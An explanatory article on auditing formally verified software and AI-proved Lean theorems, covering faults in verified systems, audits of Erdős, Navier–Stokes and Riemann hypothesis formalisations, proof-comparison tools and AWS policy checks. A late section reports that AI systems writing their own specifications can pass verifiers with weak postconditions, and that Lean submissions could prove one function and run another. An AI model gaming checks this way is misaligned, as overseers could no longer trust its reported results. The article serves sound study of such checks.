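- For the shim layer, run it without the verified code and let a fuzzer produce every behaviour that the operating system and network permit.
- For the specification, disable parts of the program and see whether the proof still succeeds, or try to prove consequences that nobody would want.
- For the tools, give them programs that ought to fail.

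Both forms of the second kind of test exposed the IronFleet gap. Random changes to three functions eventually produced versions that lacked the protection but still passed, after an average of 18 attempts for one function and 8,015 for another. The researchers also proved from the specification that a single "add 1" could leave the counter at any value. An auditor can see that this is wrong without knowing the server's code. The researchers suggest that someone other than the specification's author should write such tests, which would provide some of the independence that De Millo and colleagues asked for.

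Their toolkit detects 13 of the 16 faults. They built it after finding those faults, so its detection rate for new ones may differ.

Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in the verified systems' protocols, the complicated rules by which the servers agree, although they searched for them specifically and spent more than eight months on the study. They also sampled 555 bug reports from a year of reports on four widely used unverified systems. Twelve of these concerned the protocols, with at least one from each system. They attribute the difference to redundancy. A proved property can fail in verified code only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake that hides it, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a fault.

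### A verified compiler

Compilers allow a larger test of the same idea, because a program can generate millions of test cases for them. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which writes random C programs. The test software compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, probably one whose output is in the minority. This works only if each program has a single meaning, so Csmith has to avoid the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined.

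"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to the developers of 11 compilers. Every tested compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. Its faults were in parts the proof did not cover or in assumptions the proof relied on.

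Six were in the *front end*, the part that reads the C text, which nobody had verified at that time. For example, CompCert mistranslated the expression

−1 <= (1 && x)

The right-hand side is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and should give 1. CompCert's code gave 0 because it did not treat the comparison as signed. Partly in response to these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover such conversions.

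Two more faults concerned CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for a 16-bit number, so the lowest value it can hold is −32,768, but CompCert produced it with −44,432. The description contained no limit because CompCert relied on the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject out-of-range numbers. This assumption was correct, so the fault caused a failed compilation instead of a wrong program. With a more permissive assembler, the same omission could have been dangerous.

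CompCert was the only compiler Yang and colleagues tested that had no bugs they could find in its *middle end*, which rewrites programs to make them faster. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could no longer find any program that CompCert's development version mistranslated, which was not true of any other compiler they tested.

This is strong evidence for the verified part, but only for the kinds of programs Csmith could generate. In 2011, it did not generate strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, among other features. The measure also stops distinguishing between good compilers. The newest version of LLVM, an unverified compiler, mistranslated only about two of a million random programs in one trial. LLVM's developers had by then fixed many of the bugs that Csmith had found, so the trial was partly testing for bugs they had already fixed.

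Regehr, who helped write Csmith, later wrote that anyone who wants confidence in CompCert must either examine details such as its formal descriptions of C and the x86 processor, or compare its output with other compilers' output. The PowerPC case suggests doing both. A person reading the PowerPC description would have to notice that it omitted a limit, whereas a random test only had to produce a function with a lot of local data.

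### Assumptions written for outsiders

The developers of the seL4 kernel list the assumptions behind their proofs in *What the Proofs Assume*, written for readers who know computing but not formal verification. They say the list saves effort because a reader who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few small, specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code.

| Subject | What the proof takes as given |
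|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 hand-written lines (on ARM processors) are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines start the kernel in a consistent state |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address tables | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they do not affect the kernel's behaviour |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition under which memory behaves normally for the kernel |
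| Direct memory access | No device other than the processor and its memory unit writes to memory, or those that do behave properly |
| Side channels | The hardware model includes every route by which information can leak |

The last assumption matters only for the proof that secrets stay secret, and the developers state that it is false. Their model leaves out timing, so an attacker might learn something from how long an operation takes. The proof is still valid, but it rules out only leaks through the channels in the model, which is less than a reader would expect from the words "proof of confidentiality" alone.

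For virtual memory, the developers proved that the kernel meets a set of conditions, but they did not machine-check that the set is complete. They tell the reader that "you have to trust us" on this point. They also assume that the logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly, but they advise concerned readers to worry about the items in the table first.

Users have to check some entries themselves. Many devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, so they could overwrite the kernel. According to an answer on seL4's mailing list, the kernel cannot in general prevent this, and users have to validate the assumption that it won't happen on their own system. In van Lamsweerde's terms, this assumption is an expectation.

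The security theorems also have conditions that are not on the list. The integrity theorem, for instance, requires that isolated components have no permission to write to each other's memory. According to seL4's page on the proofs, not every property holds on every processor and configuration. An auditor of a product built on seL4 therefore has to check that the product matches the theorem, its assumptions and the configuration it covers, and only the people who built the product can supply some of the facts needed.

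### A disputed cryptographic library

A dispute over what the proofs for libcrux covered became public in 2026. Libcrux is a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, and much of its core comes with proofs in F*, a language for writing verified programs. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, a firm that offers cryptographic audits, examined libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 faults, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

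The faults in unverified code could do real harm. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) describes replacement code for Arm processors that lack a certain instruction. The code passed the wrong arguments, which led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Another fault made the library accept some digital signatures it should have rejected, according to GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* advisory. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit counter would silently return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, although its values must never repeat under the same key. GCVE's *RUSTSEC-2026-0071* (2026) records the repair, a 64-bit counter that reports an overflow.

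Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He admits that he wrote the faulty Arm code and had not tested it on a machine that used it, but maintains that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He compares libcrux with HACL*, an older library he also helped build. The older library's 245,000 lines of verified source produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, to which a compiler adds 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years of use, the project twice found mistakes in its specifications, and users more commonly found bugs in the connecting code. This is a developer's recollection rather than a study, but it fits what Fonseca and colleagues found in the shim layers.

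Symbolic Software answered the same day with three faults in the parts that Cryspen described as verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen) prints the formulas, so a reader can check the first fault by hand. It concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM shortens numbers to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *x*, a program multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor and then drop the fraction:

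(3329*x* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) ÷ 2ᵈ, rounded down

The specification added 1664 whatever the value of *d*. That number is correct for shortening, where the divisor is 3329, and somebody had apparently copied it from there.

| Bits (*d*) | Number to expand (*x*) | Specification | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Symbolic Software claims that the specification is wrong for every input at the five lengths it lists (1, 4, 5, 10 and 11 bits). The formulas show that this is true for the first four. At 11 bits, the specification is wrong for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and zero is not one of them. Testing whether zero expands to zero would therefore have revealed the fault at the other four lengths but not at 11 bits.

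The second fault is in the specification of encryption, which adds a polynomial in a transformed representation to two others in the ordinary one without first converting it back, so the result is meaningless. The program and the English comment above it both use the correct formula, so an auditor could have found the fault by comparing the formal condition with the comment line by line, without testing anything.

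In both cases, libcrux's program was right and its specification wrong. An attempt to prove that the program meets the specification should therefore have failed and led somebody to the mistake, as with "strictly ascending" order. No sound checker could have accepted a proof that the program as it stood met the wrong definition, although Symbolic Software warns that finished proofs would have shown this. According to the firm, the mistakes remained for 18 months because the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, while a status document listed the module as fully verified.

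The third fault was a false statement inside a proof. According to this statement, when a program unpacks 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, each result fits in a single bit. This proof also went unchecked, because the default settings skipped slow proofs and Symbolic Software found no automatic test that turned them on. The status document recorded the file as verified, while the file's first lines gave a weaker status. Listing what a proof depends on can reveal statements that the checker accepted without proof, but only if somebody runs the listing on the build that the documentation describes.

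In a post published before the three reports, Bhargavan wrote that every change to the library must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. That is hard to reconcile with Symbolic Software's account, unless he meant only the proofs that run by default. He also wrote that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to state the guarantees more precisely.

A week later, Symbolic Software (2026) also reported an incorrect description of a processor's multiplication in the proofs for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. The proofs used this description as an axiom, so every result that depended on it was left unsupported. The post also identified two places where the running signature code departed from the standard, and Cryspen fixed both within weeks.

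Separate tests suggest that the key-exchange program itself works. The blogger bshastry ran it about 10 million times alongside other implementations and found no differences. Those tests could not have found any of the three faults, because they did not check the specification or the proofs.

### Where the faults lay

The three investigations used different categories. Sorted by the four locations, their findings look like this:

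| Systems | Specification | Assumption | Unverified code | Tools and build process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| CompCert (without crashes) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Some of the classifications in the table are matters of judgement. Verdi's exhausted stack is listed as a false assumption and Chapar's duplicated packets as faulty code, though the duplicated packets could go under either heading. The false statement about 12-bit numbers is listed as a failure of the build process, because any run of the checker should have rejected it.

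Unverified code accounts for 25 of the 37 faults. An auditor who reads only the specification and the listed assumptions would not see that code, and would need to ask where the proof stops and who has tested the code outside it. However, the figure partly reflects where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier from their study, and a wrong result from a running program is easier to notice than a specification that accepts too much. For example, IronFleet's missing requirement would have caused no harm until a programmer broke the code that compensated for it.

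None of these numbers measures the rate at which verified systems fail. The investigators chose systems that interested them, three of which were prototypes, and nobody knows how many faults they missed or how many other verified systems people have searched without publishing a result. Counts also depend on reporting. Since February 2026, Cryspen has issued an advisory for every libcrux release that fixes a bug, under its *Security Policy*. The number of recorded faults in libcrux will therefore probably rise even if its code improves, and a library whose maintainers publish nothing will look safer.

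## Audits of formal statements proved by AI

Most of the faults that investigators found in libcrux and the other verified systems were in code outside the proofs. A theorem in pure mathematics has no surrounding code and assumes nothing about hardware or networks. A reader who trusts the checker that accepted the proof only has to decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Since late 2025, AI systems have solved a series of open problems in Lean, so mathematicians have had to judge this repeatedly, in public and often within days.

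### What a reviewer has to read

Most Lean theorems use definitions from Mathlib, a library that mathematicians maintain together. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the function ζ equals zero, in a couple of lines: if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor any of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because ζ has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value for every input. Mathlib therefore gives ζ(1) a placeholder value, and the exclusion stops it from affecting the conjecture.

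Other conventions of this kind can mislead a reader. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. The claim that *n* − 1 is smaller than *n* for every natural number *n* therefore fails when *n* is 0.

The reviewer has to read the theorem with all its conditions, every definition it uses directly or indirectly, and the list of axioms. Some conditions may be far from the theorem, because Lean lets an author declare variables and conditions earlier in the file. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) warned that a few inconsistent variables placed before a theorem could make a worthless proof look believable. He also thought that every axiom beyond the standard ones makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

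How much a reviewer has to read depends more on the subject than on the length of the statement. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, describes the risk of a wrong statement as relatively low there because most of the conjectures involve only integers and elementary operations. The formal statement of Hartshorne's conjecture in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection that researchers at Google DeepMind maintain with outside contributors, is also just a few lines long, but a reviewer has to know what vector bundles, projective space and splittings mean in that library.

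### The Kepler conjecture

People had to audit formal statements even before AI systems wrote proofs. The Kepler conjecture states that balls of equal size cannot be packed more densely than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges. Thomas Hales's proof relied so heavily on computer calculation that the referees could not fully certify it before the journal published it. In 2003, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof.

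The theorem that Flyspeck proved takes some reading. Suppose the balls have radius 1, and call the set of their centres *V*. For every such packing there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1, the number of centres within distance *r* of the origin is at most

π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

As *r* grows, the second term becomes negligible compared with the first, which corresponds to filling π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. The theorem depends on the definition of a packing, which requires any two centres to be at least 2 apart. If somebody had typed 3 instead, the theorem would still have been true and the checker would have accepted the proof, but the theorem would not have applied to balls that touch.

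Adams (2016), in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, uses Flyspeck as a running example to argue that formal proofs need a rigorous audit by someone outside the project. He points out that formalisations can themselves contain errors, that mathematicians had no accepted process for checking them, and that few people seemed worried about this.

The Flyspeck team worked with its definitions for more than ten years, so its members had many chances to notice if one behaved strangely. Recent AI proofs lack this advantage, because nobody gains that experience with the definitions when a machine writes the proof in a day.

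### How often formal statements are wrong

*miniF2F*, a set of school-competition problems, was for years the usual test for AI provers. In 2022 a reader noticed that a similar problem in an OpenAI blog post had a condition on the function *f* instead of one on *g*. Polu (2022), replying for OpenAI, agreed that the statement was inaccurate and "as a consequence much easier than the original one", although the proof was valid for the statement as written. He explained that student contractors had written these statements and that people make mistakes.

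*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) checked miniF2F and corrected both its formal and English statements. Some English versions gave a wrong solution. For other problems, the English asked for an answer that the formal statement already contained, so a prover only had to confirm a number that a contestant would have had to find. The researchers released two corrected versions of the benchmark. One keeps the simpler task and changes the English to match, and the other restores the original question, including the multiple-choice options.

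*Formal Conjectures* has better figures on errors. It contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems, and its maintainers have corrected 291 that did not express the intended mathematics. In at least 83 per cent of these cases, the informal text was accurate and explicit, and the error arose in the translation into Lean. In other cases the informal text was at fault. Erdős problem 978 asks whether the values of a polynomial *f* avoid divisibility by certain prime powers infinitely often. Repeated attempts to formalise it showed that the question needed several more conditions. One is that no such prime power divides every value of *f*, because otherwise the answer is trivially no.

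The maintainers take more care than most. People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Over a third of the collection consists of small supporting statements, nearly all of them proved, that test whether the definitions behave as expected. Provers such as DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly try to prove or disprove every statement in the repository. When people inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements rather than new mathematics. An unexpectedly easy proof of a famous open problem makes people suspicious, whereas they may not think to check an easy proof about a sorting program.

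Even so, an audit of 100 statements from the first frozen version, all outside the open problems, found 14 that were unfaithful:

| Effect of the fault | Statements |
|---|---|
| A small change of meaning that leaves a valid problem, at least as hard | 7 |
| Nobody can prove the statement as written | 4 |
| The statement claims less than intended | 3 |

The researchers call 14 per cent a lower bound. Nobody counted the faulty statements that reviewers had stopped earlier, so the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers catch faults. It does suggest that expert reviewers miss a fair number. If the rate held for the whole collection, about 1,000 statements would be wrong, more than three times as many as the maintainers have fixed, but the sample may not be typical. Most of these faults would not let a prover claim credit for proving less than intended, and only the last three statements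 in the table carry that risk.

Automatic provers are also unlikely to expose every kind of fault. They find statements that an error has made easy to prove or refute, but a misstated conjecture that is still as hard as the original will go unnoticed until somebody reads it closely.

### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its AI system, Aristotle, had proved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem had been open for almost 30 years. Boris Alexeev had given Aristotle the version in *Formal Conjectures*.

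The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of given bases, using each power of each base at most once. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1) for each base *d* must add up to at least 1. For example, the bases 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

If the powers start at *d*⁰ = 1, the proof takes a few lines. In ascending order, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. For any number *x* in this list, the powers of each *d* that are less than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, so all the powers less than *x* add up to at least *x* − 1. Each entry therefore exceeds the total of the earlier ones by at most 1, so every whole number is a sum of entries in the list.

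The short argument fails for a harder version, in which the powers start higher, so that 1 is no longer available, and the bases have no factor common to all of them. The condition on the bases is needed because bases that were all multiples of 3, for example, would produce only multiples of 3.

Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, began discussing the AI system Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 on the Lean forum on 30 November. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College thought there was some issue with the formal statement, and he wanted somebody who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that it was right before anyone got excited. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, answered within hours. He confirmed that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem Erdős asked in at least one source, but it was the easier of two versions. The harder version is in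 the original 1996 paper, which Erdős wrote with three colleagues, and Aristotle's proof did not appear to address it. The easier version comes from two rather obscure collections of problems published under Erdős's name alone in 1997.

According to *Formal Conjectures*, the formal statement initially had a different fault, an unintended extra condition, which Aristotle's proof never used. Alexeev could therefore claim a slightly stronger result than the one he had asked for. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes him as believing he had a faithful formalisation of "(a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page".

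Only Erdős could have settled whether the easier version expressed what he wanted to know, and he died in 1996. Mindplex also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the harder problem, but called this pure speculation. As weak evidence against it, he noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, as if its authors had overlooked it.

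Aristotle proved the result without the extra condition, and so answered the question on the website, which Erdős had asked in two published collections. Its success was therefore not due only to a faulty formalisation. A reviewer who compared the formal statement only with the English beside it could have caught the extra condition, but would not have learned that a harder version existed. Learning that required knowing the original paper, as Bloom did.

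### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. For the main theorem, OpenAI used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing little more than its notation and file headings. People outside OpenAI had therefore seen the statement before there was a proof it could have been tailored to.

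OpenAI also published a paper, and described the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared the two and found that the Lean versions of several intermediate results, such as Lemma 8.6, require stronger conditions on the derivatives of various functions than the paper's versions do. Proving a lemma under stronger conditions does not prove it under weaker ones, so the Lean code does not guarantee that the paper's argument is right.

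This does not affect the theorem itself. As Pollack pointed out, a reader who wants to know whether the formal theorem is true can ignore the intermediate results. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to learn the method from the paper or reuse Lemma 8.6, because they may assume that a machine has checked what they are reading.

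On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, there are about 156 formal statements for people to compare with their English versions.

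The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two used. It revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but worried about the majority that had no Lean proof.

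Those errors were in the manuscripts. Judging the Lean statements takes specialists, and each specialist can judge only a few. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Because so few have been checked so far, the absence of reported mismatches in the October statements is weak evidence that they are all faithful.

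OpenAI's smaller August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, did more to help such a reader. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a file in the repository that lists twelve main results, each with its exact name in Lean, its location and the axioms it uses. A reviewer could read these twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The same file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", making clear that an AI system did the review, so a reader who wants the independent review that De Millo and colleagues asked for must still provide it.

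### Seventeen million lines

The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, too much for anyone to referee in the ordinary way.

The next day, Rubinstein (2026) published a check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He displayed the five main theorems exactly as they appear in Lean and explained why they mean the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He scanned all the files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, compiled them, and listed the axioms, which were the three standard ones. Lean's *kernel*, the small core that checks each step, accepted every file. A second, independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729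 declarations the five theorems depend on. Rubinstein ran the check with a version of Claude, but he published the scripts, so others can repeat it without Claude.

Sutherland also tested the statement's meaning. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he confirmed that the proof was of the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, then used it to derive statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent. If a faulty definition had made the formal hypothesis too weak, he would probably have been unable to derive them. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both "the statement and the proof" within about a day.

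This is the best case for human audits of machine proofs. Careful people could judge a handful of short statements quickly, even though they could not follow the argument. Rubinstein's draft guide to the argument ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove outright. But conditions were unusually good. The conjecture is among the most famous in mathematics, its formal definition was already in a public library, and many experts set aside other work to look. Hardly any of the October manuscripts will get that much attention.

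### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

When a statement is written before its proof, software can check that the proof proves that statement. Comparing the text is not enough, because a submitted file can keep the statement's wording but change its meaning, for instance by redefining "at most".

*Comparator*, a tool that the Lean reference manual presents as the "gold standard" for proofs from an untrusted source, needs a *challenge file*, which contains the trusted statement with its proof left blank. It then works in four steps:

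1. It builds the challenge file and the submission separately, each in a sandbox that limits what the code can do to the computer.
2. It checks that everything the trusted statement refers to is the same in both.
3. It checks that the submitted proof uses only axioms from a permitted list.
4. It replays the submission through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through a second kernel.

If all this succeeds, the submission proves the same statement as the challenge file. The tool has its own trusted base, which includes the sandbox and at least one correct kernel, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

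*SafeVerify* does a similar job on compiled files. In November 2025, Böving, Rute and Wieser (2025) discussed its limits, including that it accepted any file a submission imported without checking it. Tools of this kind can also be too strict, because identical text in two files sometimes produces slightly different internal forms. Such a false alarm takes someone about an hour to resolve, which is acceptable.

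Neither tool can check whether the challenge file is right. Rute thinks their use often rests on the unrealistic assumption that the statement came from an independent party whom the reader trusts. If an AI system wrote the theorem, the definitions and the challenge file, a successful comparison shows only that the system was consistent. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends putting a formalisation's theorem statements in a separate directory and using the tools to check the proofs against them. A person then has to read only that short directory and any definitions it relies on.

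*Formal Conjectures* goes further and provides statements written before anybody has a proof, so they can't have been adjusted to fit one. Its statements served this purpose for the Navier–Stokes result. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere, formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed both results.

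A person still has to inspect some answers as well as statements. If a problem asks which numbers have a property, a prover could answer "the numbers that have this property" and prove that answer correct in one step. The collection separates the answer from the proof, so a reader can at least see the prover's answer.

### When a model also writes the specification

Few programs have an existing specification in a public library, so the specification is usually new, and an AI system often writes it along with the program and the proof. If the system is counted as successful whenever the verifier accepts the result, the easiest way to succeed is to write a weak specification. This can happen without any intention to cheat, since the model may try several specifications and keep the first one it can prove.

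Silva and colleagues tested ProofPulse on model-written programs. People had labelled 34 of the programs' 218 postconditions (16 per cent) as too weak, although every program had passed the verifier. The models were old and the exercises small. Current agents may do much better, or they may do worse on harder tasks where a full proof is difficult.

Benchmark designers guard against this by checking the model's specification against material the model can't see. In CLEVER, a model has to prove its specification equivalent to a hidden reference, so "the output is ascending" fails if the reference also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input. VERINA tests whether the specification rejects wrong outputs. Both checks depend on material that people prepared, and half of CLEVER's references turned out to be arguably wrong. Outside a benchmark there is no reference, but someone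 on the team can still write down a few unacceptable outputs before the model starts, and the team can reject any specification that accepts one.

Auditing software proved in Lean, unlike auditing mathematics, includes checking that the code that runs is the code in the proof. Lean has keywords that make the computer run different code, usually for speed, so a submission could prove a slow sorting function correct and run something else. SafeVerify's page on Reservoir says the tool does not catch these keywords, and suggests searching the source text for them and banning them. It also warns that some functions can satisfy a declared result type by looping forever, so a function declared to return a sorted list might never return anything.

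## Review tools in use and what practitioners report

Several organisations now offer tools for people who have to judge the formal version of a company's rules, such as those on parental leave or on who may open a folder. These people are usually administrators or personnel managers with other work to do. Such rules will never attract as many expert readers as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts began reading within a day.

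### Who can open the folder

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) control access to their data with *policies*, short formal texts whose rules allow or deny requests. Traditionally, to verify a policy, someone first specifies who should have access, and a solver then answers yes or no. AWS's *One click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020) contrasts this with IAM Access Analyzer, a tool that works out who has access and lets the data's owner decide whether that is what she wants, so nobody has to write a specification first.

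Nobody could read a list of every allowed request, because each combination of user, account and network address counts as a different one. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, therefore group requests into *findings*, which are short statements of who has access. Suppose that anyone on the office network may read a folder, and that members of a partner company may read it from anywhere. The policy allows millions of different requests, but two findings cover them:

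- anyone, from the office network
- members of the partner company, from any network

The tool computes the findings by turning the policy into a logical formula and querying an SMT solver about it with increasingly specific conditions taken from the policy. The findings must cover every allowed request, and they should be few and fit the allowed access closely. On a large set of real policies, the tool took less than a second per finding.

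The owner might have forgotten that visitors also use the office network, and the first finding could remind her. If she intended the access, she archives the finding. Otherwise she changes the policy. The findings don't include people who should have access but lack it. Those people will probably complain, whereas people with too much access won't, so it makes sense for the tool to focus on policies that are too weak.

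Fast, accurate findings are useful only if owners judge them correctly. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) measured how well people judge the output of a related tool, PolicySummarizer. The tool computes an exact description of the requests a policy allows, then uses a language model to simplify it. It counts requests to measure how closely the simplified description matches the exact one, and shows the exact one if the match falls below the user's threshold.

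The tool raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39 to 93 per cent, though the gain on easier parts may have been smaller. Vatsa and colleagues also found that language models explained policies fluently but could not reason about them precisely, even from their own explanations. The counting step protects readers when such an explanation is wrong.

### Turning a handbook into rules

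Access policies are formal from the start, but a staff handbook is not. Automated Reasoning checks, which AWS sells as part of its Amazon Bedrock service, translate such a document into logic and then test whether a chatbot's answers agree with it. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* describes how language models extract *variables*, such as the number of months an employee has worked, and rules that connect them. One of the example rules is:

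if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave

The same page recommends writing source documents in clear sentences. Its example sentence gives leave to full-time employees with "at least 12 months" of service, but the rule requires more than 12. AWS doesn't present the rule as a translation of that sentence, but a reader who took it for one could easily miss that it excludes employees with exactly 12 months of service.

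To help the user review the extracted policy, a quality report flags unused variables and contradictory rules. Another view lists the statements in the source document and links each one to the rules based on it. A statement with no linked rule may have been left out of the policy, and the model may have inferred any rule that isn't linked to a statement. AWS suggests showing this view to the people who wrote the document, who don't need to read any logic to use it. The software also scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the document the policy covers and how faithfully. Somebody still has to read the links, because a high overall score could hide one wrong rule about who gets leave.

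After this review, the user can test the policy. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends starting with scenarios that the software generates from the rules, with the most suspicious first. In one example, a full-time employee who has worked for three months is eligible for parental leave. The user gives the scenario a thumbs down and explains that employees need 12 months.

A rule like the one above permits this scenario because it grants leave to people who meet the condition but doesn't deny it to anyone else. A reader could easily miss this gap in the rule, but the scenario makes it obvious. GPT-4's specification of the elements shared by two lists needed "if and only if" to close a similar gap.

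Generated scenarios only show situations that the rules allow, so they will not reveal a rule that wrongly denies leave. The user therefore also needs tests made up of a question, an answer and the expected verdict. These tests check whether the software translates ordinary language correctly, for example by turning "2 years" into 24 months. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes software that writes such tests from the source document. This saves work, but the tests may contain the same misreadings of the document as the rules.

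AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) reports that since June 2026 the software can also revise a policy until it passes the user's tests. The user approves each change before it takes effect, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*. Once software has fitted the rules to the tests, passing them is weak evidence that the rules are right. For example, a rule that denied leave to people with exactly three months of service would satisfy the user who objected to that scenario but still allow leave after four months. An auditor should hold back some tests and run them only after the revision.

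Even a correct policy covers only what its variables can express. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a student says he can submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the software may mark the claim valid. It will probably list the fake note as text it could not translate, which AWS tells users to treat as a warning.

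### A counterexample that depends on one word

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) is AWS's account of the method. In a later version, An, Bayless and colleagues give an example that would be hard to check by eye. A park charges $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee. They can pay up to half of the resulting price with credits, but doing so cuts their discount to 25 per cent. Credits cost $0.60 for each dollar of admission and come in packs of five. A 10 per cent tax applies to "the final expense".

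A visitor over 65 has $35.40 in the low season, and the chatbot tells her that this isn't enough. Two language models agreed with the chatbot, but the solver found a way in:

| | No credits | 15 credits, bought for $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Fee after discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $32.13 |
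| What she spends including tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

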